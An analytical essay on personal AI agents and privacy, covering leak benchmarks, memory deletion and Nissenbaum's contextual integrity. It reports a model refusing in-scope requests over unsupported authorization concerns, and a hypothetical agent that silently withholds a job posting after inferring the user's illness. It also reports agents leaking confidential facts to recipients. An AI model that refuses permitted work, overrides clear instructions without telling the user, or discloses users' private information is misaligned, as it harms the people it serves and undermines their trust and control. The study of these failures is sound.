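GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, it had leaked 25.1% after 40 tasks. If every task gave every fact an independent 0.1% chance of leaking, 3.9% of the facts would leak at least once in 40 tasks (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). The measured 9.6% is about two and a half times as high.

This comparison is rough. The 0.1% is rounded, so the actual rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which puts the expected share between 2.0% and 5.8%. Tasks also differ, since a message to a close friend invites more disclosure than a loan application. A fact can count as leaked only in tasks where it should stay out, so most facts have fewer than 40 chances to leak. If the 0.1% comes from one task for each of the ten people, it represents one or two leaked facts, too few to extrapolate from confidently.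 A rate of 0.25% per task would be enough to produce the 9.6%.

The cumulative leak rate rose from 9.6% after one run to 25.1% after five. It would have reached 39.6% if the leaks in each run had been unrelated to those in the others, and stayed at 9.6% if the same facts had leaked every time. So some facts leak repeatedly, while others leak by chance. Someone whose agent sends a similar update every month gets closer to the full 25.1% than someone who asks for five drafts and sends only one.

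### Privacy prompts and newer models

The researchers also tested GPT-5 with three prompts. Two urged caution, and the stricter one told it to put privacy above all else and include only facts without which the message would fail. Both reduced leaks, but the messages also left out more of what the recipient needed. The third prompt stressed completing the task and had the opposite effect. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it describes models as "sharing everything or nothing", because GPT-5 only shared somewhat more or somewhat less of both the facts the recipient needed and those it should have withheld. Reasoning instead reduced leaks with hardly any loss of needed facts, as shown by comparing a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering with one that doesn't.

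In another test on GPT-5, the researchers kept the number of needed facts fixed while adding more and more inappropriate ones. Leaks rose steadily, and the messages became no more complete, which is unsurprising because the added facts weren't useful for the task. But much of what a real agent saves isn't useful for any given task either.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about the models inside today's agents. Progress may not be steady, though. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after further training and found that training for helpfulness can make them worse at keeping irrelevant memories out of their responses. In its example, a model includes an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

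*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticizes the benchmark because many of its memories make sense only alongside others, and because much of the released data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some of the missing labels may be deliberate, since Mireshghallah and colleagues left disputed cases unlabeled. A more important limit here is that each memory only states a fact about the user, so the models had to judge from that fact and the recipient alone. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often an agent breaks a confidence like the sister's.

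### What deletion leaves behind

Matt Robb and Shane Mac cut off their agents' access after things went wrong. When a user disconnects an application, the agent's next query to it fails, but the provider already has whatever earlier queries returned. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, gives the example of a credit card in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. An agent with access to the card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, and there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

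How much data remains after a user disconnects an app depends partly on the design. Mistral AI's *How can I control or delete data connected to third-party tools?* distinguishes connections that read a mailbox or calendar only on request from those that keep an indexed copy of the content. The first kind leaves no index to delete, though anything the assistant has already written into a chat is also a copy. According to Meta's *How to disconnect apps from AI glasses*, disconnecting an app also removes the associated data from Meta AI. A company can therefore delete data when a user disconnects an app, but it would still have to decide whether a conclusion drawn from that data counts as associated data.

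OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered detail completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to check the memory summary, other chats, stored files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account* explains how long deleted chats are kept.

| What the user does | What it achieves | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnects an app | Stops new queries | Chats and memories that already contain its data |
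| Deletes a chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days | A memory saved from it; data OpenAI has de-identified or must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Deletes a saved memory | Removes that memory | The original chat; a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off ChatGPT's Memory | Stops sharing with the dot | What the dot already has |

Dots give users less control over memories than ChatGPT does. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". They can delete the whole dot or ask OpenAI to delete or correct personal information, though their rights vary by place. Muse users can delete their message history and some other information. Meta lets users of Meta AI, its general chatbot, remove a single remembered detail in the settings or by telling the chatbot to forget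 it.

Deleting the source of a memory can even make the memory more dangerous. If the brother had discussed his sister's news with ChatGPT and later deleted the chat out of loyalty to her, the separate memory might survive without her request for secrecy. Similarly, if the woman with the Tuesday appointments deleted the calendar entry and the charity's letter, the note inferring cancer treatment would remain, with nothing left to check it against.

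### Whether an old norm still applies

Once the sister has told her mother about the baby, the agent can mention it freely. Other facts become less suitable to mention with time. Neighbors may talk about a man's arrest the week it makes the local paper, but many people would think it unfair to bring it up when he applies for a job fifteen years later.

An agent should judge each later use of remembered information as a new flow and treat any promise attached to the information as binding until it expires. It can't simply apply the norm from the day it learned the information. It also can't consider only current relationships, because a confidence between friends would then lapse when the friendship ended, which is often when it matters most. To honor a promise, the agent would need to know what was promised and when, and a note containing only the information records neither.

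Time is not one of the five parameters. A transmission principle can include a time limit, as "don't tell Mum yet" does, but people seldom say how long a confidence should last. At a June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity, Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi proposed "data distance" to account for time. They define it as how psychologically distant an AI's output about a person feels to that person. A prediction about someone's distant future, for example, is more distant than an inference about their present state.

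*The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarizes a survey in which Shore Ingber and Andalibi showed 598 people short scenarios. The scenarios varied the type of information, its distance in time and the recipient, such as an advertiser, a government agency, a technology firm or a medical team. People found it more appropriate to pass on inferences close to the present than distant predictions, especially about identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of the nearer inferences. This may be surprising, since inferences about the present are usually more accurate and so expose more.

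The survey also measured digital resignation, the feeling that there is no point in trying to control what happens to one's data. To the researchers' surprise, more resigned people judged the flows less appropriate. If that holds for agents, continued use of an agent is weak evidence that people approve of what it does with their data.

These results bear only indirectly on old memories. The survey looked at how far in the future a predicted event was, not how long ago someone shared a fact, and its scenarios gave the AI outputs public-interest purposes, which most of a personal agent's work doesn't have. But an agent with years of notes has good material for long-range predictions, such as whether its user will want children or leave her profession, and people in the survey were less willing to see long-range predictions passed on.

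## How contextual integrity judges a combination of permitted flows

The company behind an agent could defend a compositional inference by arguing that if every step was innocent, the result must be too. It could say that the woman with the Tuesday appointments let the agent read her calendar and her mail, that the agent combined a calendar entry and a letter it already had, and that anyone may draw conclusions from what they lawfully know. The note about cancer treatment would then have violated nobody's privacy.

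Courts accepted this kind of reasoning long before AI agents existed. In *United States v. Scott* (1992), a federal appeals court sided with tax investigators who had taken shredded documents from a man's garbage and reassembled them. The strips were 5/32 of an inch wide, and none was useful on its own. The court reasoned that the man had knowingly taken a risk by throwing them out, and that officials may apply "human ingenuity" to evidence in the public domain.

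Nissenbaum discusses the case in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) as one form of what she calls the normative "knock-down" argument. The argument is persuasive partly because the information looks trivial, so even a weak competing interest seems to outweigh the wish to keep it private. People also reveal the information themselves. Someone who walks downtown in a red sweater can't expect passers-by to look away, forget the sweater or keep quiet about it, because that would restrict other people's freedom far too much. Even some defenders of privacy accepted this point, including the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman, who held that people need privacy to form a sense of self but granted that nobody has a right never to be seen on a crowded street.

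Businesses relied on the argument too. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM with the addresses, incomes and buying tendencies of about 120 million Americans. Some of this information was inferred. About 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies canceled the product in January 1991. Executives still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, because it used only information from the public domain. Nissenbaum thought the protesters had won very little, because nobody had established what was wrong with the product. By 1998, other databases had far surpassed it.

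### Ten glimpses and one record

Nissenbaum answered in 1998 that the argument blurs what people have agreed to. Supermarket shoppers accept that other shoppers will see what is in their carts, but they have not agreed that a company may collect this information, sell it and use it to model their behavior. Exposing something is different from giving up control of it. Copyright already depends on this difference, since an author can publish a book and keep the rights. Nissenbaum made this comparison without claiming that people own the facts about themselves.

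She had two objections to aggregation. It nearly always moves information from a setting where it belonged to one where it doesn't, and the combined information exposes people far more than the separate pieces do. In her example, one stranger sees a man in chinos and a blue polo shirt. Another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. None of the four learns much, but anyone with all four observations could start guessing about his family, his habits and his politics.

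The 1998 paper used the phrase "contextual integrity", but Nissenbaum admitted that she did not yet have a theory of contexts. She developed one in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), which distinguishes norms of appropriateness, about what information suits a context, from norms of distribution, about where it may travel. Zimmer explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) that the theory starts from the claim that such norms govern every arena of life, including public places. Aggregation typically breaks the norms of distribution. For example, a store may properly know what it sold to a customer, but a problem arises when that information leaves the store.

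The 2004 article also draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that each sphere of life should distribute its goods by its own principles, so that money, for instance, doesn't buy public office. This argument allowed Nissenbaum to call public surveillance unjust and even tyrannical, because surveillance can turn what a company learns at the checkout into power over someone in another part of life.

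*Privacy in Context* has a chapter on databases, *Knowing Us Better than We Know Ourselves*, and states the norms in terms of the five parameters. In extracts on Internet2's website, Nissenbaum rejects the idea that information shared with anyone is "up for grabs", because that idea ignores who receives the information. If it were true, a company that compiles files on millions of people would be no worse than a neighborhood gossip.

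In the 2019 article on the data food chain, Nissenbaum returned to the supermarket. Ten people who see a shopper's cart on ten occasions, she wrote, are not the same for privacy as one party that records and stores what is in it. The five parameters show where the difference lies:

| Parameter | Ten shoppers glance at the cart | One company records it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The shopper | The shopper |
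| Recipient | Ten strangers, once each | One company, every time |
| Subject | The shopper | The shopper |
| Information type | Groceries | Groceries |
| Transmission principle | In passing, and the shopper can look back | Recorded, stored and perhaps sold |

This reply works well against data brokers, which people never chose to deal with, but it is weaker against a personal agent. The recipient has changed in much the same way, since the calendar application and the mail service each held one clue and the agent now has both. But the woman chose this recipient herself and clicked Allow for each account. Nissenbaum's point about consent still has some force, because the woman asked for help with a free morning and an unpaid bill, not for a summary of her health. But permission to read a whole inbox covers much more than a shopper accepts by pushing a cart past strangers.

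The company might also claim that no information left its context, because the assistant is the context. Nissenbaum (2015) answers a similar argument in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed that companies respect the context in which consumers provide data, and companies tended to interpret "context" as their own platform or business model. AT&T, for example, praised new media because content could be used in ways nobody had expected when it was collected. If the context is a company's own platform or business model, the company sets the expectations it has to meet, so the principle forbids very little. Nissenbaum therefore insists that "context" must mean the social domain, whatever technology people use in it.

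### Vitamins and pregnancy

The Target case needs a different reply, because the recipient stayed the same. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the department store analyzed its customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Customers could accept that Target held their purchase history and still be shocked that it knew about a pregnancy. Likewise, Facebook users know that the company has their list of friends, but a man's position in that network can reveal that he is gay even if he has posted nothing about it.

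Nissenbaum describes both cases with the metaphor of a data food chain, in which higher-order data depend on lower-order data as animals high in a food chain depend on what lies below them. Target used lower-order data about purchases of toiletries and vitamins to infer pregnancy. The dispute is over which norms apply to the inferred information.

In common commercial practice, the norms for the lower-order data travel up the chain, so a company that may hold the record of the vitamins may also hold the pregnancy. Nissenbaum traces this to three premises:

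1. Companies are entitled to the original data, which customers hand over in exchange for a service under the terms of a privacy policy.
2. Data are property, so a company may buy, sell or swap them, or take over another company to get them.
3. A company that infers something new from data it legitimately holds has not compromised anyone's privacy.

She writes that anyone who challenges the third premise can expect scorn and a lecture on the First Amendment and the right to think. Common sense suggests that the norms should apply in the other direction, so that the norms for information about pregnancy would also cover information about the vitamins.

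Nissenbaum adopts neither direction as a rule. She argues that how someone infers one fact from another doesn't determine whether the resulting flow is appropriate. Pregnancy is a different type of information from vitamin purchases and has its own norms. A woman usually decides when to tell her partner, doctor and friends, and a department store doesn't obviously belong among them. In another of her examples, a medical insurer acquires a fitness-tracking company's data and predicts heart disease from weight, habits and step counts. If a clinic had found the disease, strict confidentiality would have applied, and inferring it from fitness data doesn't by itself remove that expectation.

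This reply is the stronger of the two for personal agents because it holds even when the user chose the recipient and permitted every source. Permission to read a calendar entry and a fundraising letter doesn't determine who may hold a conclusion about cancer drawn from them, however probable that conclusion is.

It assumes that people already have norms for the inferred fact. They do for heart disease, but data brokers also sort people into categories they invent, such as "rural everlasting", for older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the country. Nobody has a settled expectation about who may know that someone is rural everlasting. Nissenbaum sees no sharp distinction between such labels and natural concepts, because both group people for different treatment, but she concedes that it may be impossible to find an established norm for comparison. In that case, she goes straight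 to the fourth thesis and weighs interests, values and purposes. Prégent argues against using the theory to judge socially disruptive technology at all.

Agents could invent such categories for a single person. Suppose Matt Robb's agent noted that he usually accepts the second offer. No custom governs sharing that fact, but any buyer would want to know it. A model might not put the pattern into words. Nissenbaum points out that machine learning can group people by their vulnerabilities without using any concept a person would recognize, but she sets that problem aside as too speculative.

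### Tighter limits on the original data

If an inference can reveal more than the data behind it, one response is to restrict the data. Nissenbaum suggests that this is sometimes justified, using fertilizer as an analogy. The Oklahoma City bombers used about as much of it as a 12.5-acre cornfield needs, an amount that would not have raised suspicion. The harmlessness of each ingredient does not justify making a bomb. Because ammonium nitrate fertilizer can be used in bombs, the US Department of Homeland Security proposed in 2011 that anyone buying more than a set amount be required to register.

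She gives two examples from personal data. Americans once used Social Security numbers freely, and calls to restrict them succeeded only after people saw how useful the numbers were for identity fraud. Records of whom people telephoned, as opposed to what they said, seemed acceptable for law enforcement to use until Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's surveillance in 2013. Many people then demanded tighter limits on those records too.

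The analogy is limited because bomb-makers depend on a few substances, while almost any piece of information can contribute to an inference about a person. Analysts have linked purchases of premium birdseed to creditworthiness, but it would be odd to regulate birdseed receipts as credit reports. The charity's letter about the cancer clinic went to thousands of people and is no more sensitive than a poster, so a rule strict enough to keep it from the agent would keep out nearly everything else. Restricting data makes most sense when one type of data supports many harmful inferences, as Social Security numbers and phone records do and location data might.

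### One errand with four outcomes

The two replies can be tested on a single task. The woman asks her agent to arrange a review meeting with her manager. The agent reads the calendar entry and the charity's letter, as before, and then one of four things happens:

- **It tells the manager.** The agent concludes that she is having cancer treatment and writes that Tuesday morning is impossible for that reason.
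- **It tells only her.** The agent reaches the same conclusion and mentions to her that it has kept Tuesday free for her treatment.
- **It acts in silence.** The agent tells nobody. But when she later asks it to collect internal job openings, it leaves out a six-month posting abroad because it has concluded that she is ill.
- **It only reads.** The agent has both items in its context window, makes no connection between them and proposes Wednesday.

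Telling the manager clearly violates contextual integrity. The information type is health, the recipient is her employer, and the agent sent the message without her knowledge. The usual norm lets an employee decide whether and when her manager hears of an illness. The agent's right to read both sources doesn't justify the disclosure, just as Target's right to its sales records doesn't extend to a customer's pregnancy. The benefits don't justify it either, since "she is busy on Tuesday" would have arranged the meeting just as well.

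When the agent tells only the woman with the Tuesday appointments, she is both the recipient and the subject. Norms rarely forbid telling people about themselves, but there are exceptions. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule under which patients may see their psychotherapy notes only with the psychiatrist's approval. An agent might also work out from a lab bill and an urgent referral that a patient's biopsy was positive, and tell the patient before the doctor has called. The patient should receive that news, but from the doctor rather than the agent. The woman with the Tuesday appointments already knows about her treatment, so the reminder itself seems harmless.

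It is harder to say whether anything had already gone wrong before the reminder. An inference takes place within one party, so it lacks the second party that a flow needs. Yet in the Facebook case, Nissenbaum argues that the company can do wrong before it tells anybody. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, then learning it through analytics is still prima facie wrong. This treats the inference as an irregular way of receiving the information, which is an awkward description because neither the man nor any one of his friends sent it.

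On this view, the conclusion about cancer was a prima facie violation as soon as the agent reached it, if the agent or its provider counts as a party separate from the user. If the agent is more like her diary, reaching the conclusion did not pass information to anyone else.

Ordinary manners are a reason not to treat every inference as a violation. If a colleague notices that a woman has switched from wine to water and guesses that she is pregnant, few people would blame him for guessing. They would judge him by what he did with the guess. But they would blame him if he had gone through her trash for a pharmacy receipt. So people seem to have norms about inference, but these norms mostly concern deliberate efforts to find something out.

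The legal scholar Jane Yakowitz, usually a critic of privacy restrictions on data, has proposed penalties of this kind, including criminal ones, for researchers who identify people in anonymized data. Nissenbaum welcomes the proposal as support for her view that being able to extract information doesn't justify extracting it. An agent that happens to infer something while looking for a free morning resembles the colleague who noticed the water, while an agent built to profile its user is closer to the one going through the trash.

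### Use as a sixth parameter

The agent that silently acts harms the woman more than the one that reminds her of her treatment, because she loses a chance at the posting and may never find out why. But the silent agent sends no message to judge, and the five parameters cover only how information is passed, not what a recipient does with it afterwards.

Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who helped to formalize the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a sixth parameter. He points out that US law frequently refers to use, notably in the privacy rules for health and financial data. In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum says she is "increasingly persuaded" because of company takeovers. If a norm bars a fitness company from passing its records to an insurer, the insurer can buy the company, and the forbidden transfer becomes an internal one. The silent agent raises the same problem on a smaller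 scale, since the information stays where it was and only the purpose it is used for changes.

The change is not yet standard. *Contextual Integrity*, a set of lecture slides from a 2025 course on trustworthy AI, still lists the original five parameters. Writing the purpose into the transmission principle gives some of the benefit without a sixth parameter. The agent would then receive calendar entries on condition that it uses them only for scheduling, and it would break that condition if it filtered job openings by a guess about illness. This works only if somebody sets the condition when granting access. Permission screens usually let users choose whether an agent may read the calendar, but not what it may conclude or do as a result. If use were a separate parameter, a norm that didn't specify a use would be visibly incomplete.

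The agent made a decision that was the woman's to make, and perhaps that wronged her more than any loss of privacy did. It would have wronged her in much the same way if she had told it about the treatment herself. Nissenbaum (2007) presented contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of personal information and expressly not as a full definition of privacy. So if the theory barely applies to the silent agent, that is no evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

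The agent that only reads made no inference, but data did pass from the calendar and mail services to the machine that runs it. If that machine's owner counts as a recipient, contextual integrity can judge these flows, and the shopping-cart reply applies because one party now holds what several held before. The 1998 paper quotes the computer scientist Larry Hunter, who imagined neighbors writing down everything they saw from their windows and pooling their notes. He thought the record's existence would change how people act in public, even if nobody ever used it.

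However, an agent can't find a free morning without reading the calendar. The case probably depends on whether it also needed to search the whole inbox. The theory is therefore easier to apply to an agent that reads and seems harmless than to one that silently acts, which is a strange result for anyone who cares mostly about harm.

### Treating inference as a flow

Nissenbaum saw that information type was becoming an unreliable basis for norms. In 2019 she was working with Datta, Sebastian Benthall and Michael Tschantz on a supplementary idea, "origin", for a world in which data yield unexpected inferences.

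A more radical revision would change what counts as a flow. *Situated Information Flow Theory*, which builds on Nissenbaum, the philosopher Fred Dretske and Judea Pearl's work on causation, describes information flows as causal flows within a larger web of causes, rather than as the movement of a fluid. It formalizes this with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. What data mean then depends on the observer, so categories such as "health information" have to be defined for a particular class of observers, taking into account what they can reasonably be expected to know already.

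On this account, the woman's calendar entry was already health information when her agent received it, because the agent had read the charity's letter. Only someone who had never heard of the clinic would see the entry as just an address. If so, the company described this flow wrongly when it called every step innocent, which undercuts the first premise of its defense.

The approach also accounts for information that an agent reveals through its actions without stating it. If the agent always refuses Tuesdays because of the treatment, the refusals carry some information about the treatment, so a manager who knows the clinic's hours might infer it.

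One drawback is that the result depends on the order in which the agent reads things. If it reads the calendar first, the charity's letter completes the health information about her, although the charity knows nothing about her. Another drawback is that the more an agent has read, the more of its user's data become sensitive, until hardly anything is safe to give it. *Situated Information Flow Theory* itself concludes that restrictions on data transfers are more precise and easier to enforce than restrictions on information flow. That is a practical reason to keep regulating what agents may read, even if the real concern is what they can learn.

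*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) combines the theory with differential privacy, a property of algorithms that add statistical noise to obscure information about the individuals in a database. The combined framework uses the norms of a context to decide how much noise is appropriate, and aims to apply the theory to machine learning. Its case study is the US census, where data from millions of other people helps to obscure each individual. This protection is missing when an agent works on one woman's mail.

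### Data without social meaning

Some data mean even less by themselves than a street address in a calendar. Nissenbaum calls them data primitives, and her examples are the electrical pulse of a mouse click, a motion sensor's signal, and a pair of GPS coordinates. She compares them to a mark in wet sand, which one walker sees as an impression and another as a man's footprint, while a good tracker might recognize the size 10 print of an escaped prisoner. People have norms about information such as whose footprint it is, but not about marks in sand, so contextual integrity has no norms to apply to data primitives.

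This is a practical problem for engineers who want to build privacy into a product, because when they choose what data to collect, they may not know what could later be inferred from it. Sensor readings from the lighting and temperature controls in a large building can show where people are and how many are in a room, and they can show much more when combined with a list of offices. Yet a maker of such controls told Nissenbaum's circle that privacy was irrelevant because its system handled only sensor readings. In another case, researchers used motion and reaction-time data from smartphones to predict whether the owners had an impulsive personality.

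Nissenbaum argues that theories of privacy as secrecy or control only postpone the problem, though they seem to avoid it because they apply to any data, meaningful or not. No one defends secrecy for all data in all circumstances, so a defender of secrecy must explain why some data should be secret, which requires saying what the data mean. Control has a similar difficulty, because a person who agrees to share accelerometer readings without knowing what they reveal has hardly made a choice. An app that respects a user's refusal to share GPS coordinates may also still work out from other signals that the user is in a hospital.

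A personal agent mostly reads text that people wrote for other people, so this gap is narrower for agents than for sensors. It remains because an agent also receives message times, reply delays and perhaps the phone's location. A year of late-night messages may reveal more about someone's marriage than any single message.

### Nissenbaum's remedies

Nissenbaum once believed that judging flows one at a time would protect privacy well enough. By 2019 she thought the scale of data processing had overwhelmed this approach. She offered no detailed recommendations in her article that year but ended it with four principles.

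1. Norms can change along the data chain, so nobody may assume that permission to hold the original data extends to what follows from them.
2. There should be no unpleasant surprises. Anyone who derives revealing facts from ordinary data should open the practice to inspection, especially where the two kinds of data have different norms.
3. Companies should explain the outcomes in terms that people can understand and act on, and should answer for derivations that break norms or that carelessly single people out.
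4. Companies should carry the burden of proving that their computations meet people's expectations and do no harm, including to those about whom they guess wrong. That they meant no harm is not enough.

Some of this would be easy to apply to agents. Users could inspect a note such as "probably having cancer treatment" if they could read it along with the entry and the letter that led to it. OpenAI's dots don't currently allow this, because users can't view individual memories. An inference that the model never writes down is much harder to inspect, and so is a posting left out of a list without notice.

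The fourth principle also answers part of a recent criticism of the theory. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis predicts that if judges adopted contextual integrity as a legal test, companies would persuade even neutral judges too often, because companies are richer than the individuals who sue them and return to court repeatedly. A company can justify a flow that departs from existing norms by arguing that it serves the purposes of the context. Google, for instance, might argue that sharing people's search histories helps them do research.

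Shifting the burden of proof would help, since a tie would then go to the user. But the two sides would still have to be weighed, and the company would supply most of the evidence. In a dispute over the missing job posting, the company would have the logs, the expert witnesses and figures on how much time the agent saves its users, while the woman would first have to find out that the posting had existed.

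## Whom the agent acts for and whose information it carries

Contextual integrity has no settled role for software that reads someone's mail on that person's instructions. Whether an agent can wrong its user just by reaching a conclusion depends on whether the agent, or the company behind it, counts as a separate party.

### Three views of one calendar query

Suppose the woman with the Tuesday appointments asks her agent to find a free morning next week, and the agent queries her calendar. The results include the clinic's street address, a meeting with her son's teacher, and a lunch invitation in which a colleague has written "thinking of quitting, need advice".

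Perhaps the agent is only a tool, like the search box in a mail program. If so, the woman is looking at her own calendar with better software. There is no second party and so no flow, and the theory doesn't apply until information goes to someone else. Engineers like this view because it gives them something definite to test. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for agents that reason about privacy before they act, gives each sensitive fact an "allow-set" of people who may learn it. A failure occurs only when the agent discloses the fact to someone outside that set, so the agent can't fail by reading. Disclosure includes exposing a fact to too many people through a group thread, and sending a message that omits the fact but lets the recipient deduce it.

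The agent could also be a delegate with a role of its own, like a secretary. A secretary receives the information in the diary on conditions that everyone understands. He may use it to arrange the day, but he may not browse it out of curiosity or tell anyone what it says. On this view the calendar query counts as a flow, and an appropriate one, but reading three years of old entries to find one free morning would be inappropriate. A secretary would probably also notice the visits to the clinic, and few employers would mind if he kept quiet about them, though they would object if he started a file on their health.

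The third possibility is that the agent is a channel to the provider, so that every query sends information to a company. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (2026) applies contextual integrity to chatbots in this way, following a conversation from the user to an AI company and sometimes on to the state. Each stage needs its own justification because the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle change along the way. The calendar query would also need a justification, which would depend on what the company may do with the entries afterwards.

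| The agent is | Who receives the entries | Verdict on the query | What would break the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Nobody new | No flow to judge | Disclosure to someone else |
| A delegate | The agent | Appropriate if the task needs it | Reading or using more than the task needs |
| A channel | The provider | Depends on the company's terms | Using the entries for the company's own ends |

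Where an agent runs helps determine whether it is a tool, a delegate or a channel. If the model and all its files stay on the user's own computer, no company receives anything, so the agent is either a tool or a delegate. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so calling it a tool ignores that Meta has the data. It also chooses what to read and whom to tell, which makes it more than a channel. Most commercial agents resemble a secretary who works for an outside company and does everything in that company's office.

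A case that remains awkward is when the same company makes both the calendar and the agent, because the query brings the entries to no new recipient. Only their use changes, and the five parameters don't describe use well.

### One agent in many roles

The comparison with a secretary is limited because an office secretary mostly deals with one side of the employer's life. Doctors and teachers are more specialized still. A teacher who hears that a pupil's parents are separating learns it as a teacher, and the purposes of schooling help guide what she should do with it. A personal agent might learn of the separation while writing to the school for the mother, then write to her manager an hour later. The mother has a role in both the school and the workplace, and the agent acts for her in each without having a role of its own.

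An agent could take on whichever role its user has at the moment. That works for a simple errand, but a single instruction can involve several roles. *AI Agents are not ready* gives the example of a user who asks for a flight home in time for a daughter's recital, and for the dentist to be rescheduled if there is a clash. The user is a traveler, a parent and a patient at once, but the airline doesn't need to know about the recital or the dental appointment.

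Giving each role a separate agent would help only if the provider kept the agents apart, and Shane Mac's agents were not kept apart. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that several agents may each use information appropriately while the company that runs them all, or the infrastructure they share, lets someone combine it.

Some people act for others in nearly everything, such as a daughter who manages her elderly father's affairs under a power of attorney. She talks to his doctor, his bank and his landlord, and she is expected to know what she should tell each of them. But she has known him all her life, and he specifically chose her to act for him.

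*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether this misfit is a reason to abandon the theory. Some want to discard contextual integrity because the settings in which agents act do not yet have well-defined norms. Others think the underlying intuition is sound and only its application has to change. The second group has the better case for information the agent sends to others, since dentists, teachers and managers still have their old roles, and people know roughly what each should be told. But few customs cover what passes between a user and an agent, and there the first group is more persuasive.

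Agents may also create new customs, according to the same paper. If agents routinely gave a reason for moving an appointment, people might come to think it rude not to give one.

### The word "agent"

A panel with Helen Nissenbaum, Yan Shvartzshnaider and Noah Apthorpe opened the June 2026 symposium with these questions. According to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider's summary of the discussion, calling software an "agent" brings in ideas from social life and philosophy, which can make it harder to see who is acting, who benefits and where the data go. Talking about agents as if they were people may lead users to overestimate how much control they have and to overlook the company's commercial incentives and conflicts of interest. The summary doesn't attribute these points to individual speakers, so they may not be Nissenbaum's views.

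In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, and owes that person loyalty. In everyday English, the word "agent" doesn't make clear who the principal is. For example, an insurance agent who visits a customer at home may be working for the insurer, and a customer who assumes the agent is working for them will probably say too much.

A simple remedy is to describe each flow without the word "agent". "My agent checked my calendar" becomes "Meta's computers received my appointments because I asked for a free morning." This version names the recipient and the purpose, and it shows that the company acted at the user's request.

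The panel thought contextual integrity was well suited to such problems because it focuses on flows and community norms instead of individual consent. It also thought researchers may need new ways to map flows and to judge conflicts between users' interests and companies' incentives. A year earlier, the PrivaCI symposium report (2025) had suggested building roles like a trustee's into the theory's parameters and extending the theory to non-human "agents" that influence social life without being subjects themselves.

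### What delegation adds

An information flow can match the usual norms even if the user never authorized it. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority covers what an agent can reasonably believe the principal wants. Apparent authority covers what an outsider can reasonably believe, based on the principal's behavior. Matt Robb's "always allow" permission gave Muse more authority than he realized, and a buyer who received messages from Robb's account had good reason to trust them.

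An agent can also interpret its authority too narrowly. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) tested a model on 47 scenarios based on legal duties. In some failures, the model refused requests that were within its authority, citing authorization concerns that nothing in the scenario supported. Greenwood describes a tension between the duty to carry out a task faithfully and the duty to stay within its scope. A designer who penalizes only overreach will get an agent that keeps asking for permission, and its user may well respond by clicking "always allow".

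Users state a goal and leave the steps to the agent, so their instructions never fully express what they meant. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two legal models of loyalty. An agent follows directions under the obedience model and uses more discretion under the best-interests model, as when an email provider keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who pose this choice in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), favor the best-interests model for digital platforms because people can't follow what such complex systems do well enough to give adequate instructions.

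That model has a serious drawback for personal agents. The agent that hid a posting abroad because it had inferred an illness might have been acting in what it judged to be the woman's best interests. An obedient agent would have listed every opening, as she asked. An agent can use the user's best interests to fill a gap in an instruction, but they are a poor reason to depart from a clear instruction without telling the user.

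Loyalty can also fail because of instructions that the user never sees. Companies usually give a model a system prompt, which is a set of standing directions added to every conversation. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that secret directions can conflict with what the user wants. When they do, the user loses part of the benefit even if the agent completes the task, and agency law treats that loss as a harm. For example, a hidden instruction to favor certain hotels might cost a traveler $40 a night. The user would see no loss at all from a hidden instruction to note anything useful to advertisers while reading the mail.

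Finally, someone has to be accountable for an agent's mistakes. *Regulating AI Agents* mentions that in 2025 a startup's agent inadvertently disclosed confidential information about a possible acquisition. A human employee who did this might lose their job or reputation. *AI agent agency* argues that agency law works by restraining self-interested people through such consequences, while AI agents have no reputational stakes or self-preserving motives. So the law has to put pressure on the many people behind the agent, including those who train the model, host it, build the product and supply its tools.

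In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks places responsibility on the deployer, the business that puts the system in front of users. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would bind the model's developer as well. Holding the deployer responsible greatly helps the person harmed by giving them one obvious party to pursue, and the deployer usually chooses the permission screen and the default settings. If the model is at fault, the deployer is better placed than the user to recover the money from the developer.

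### The case for fiduciary duties

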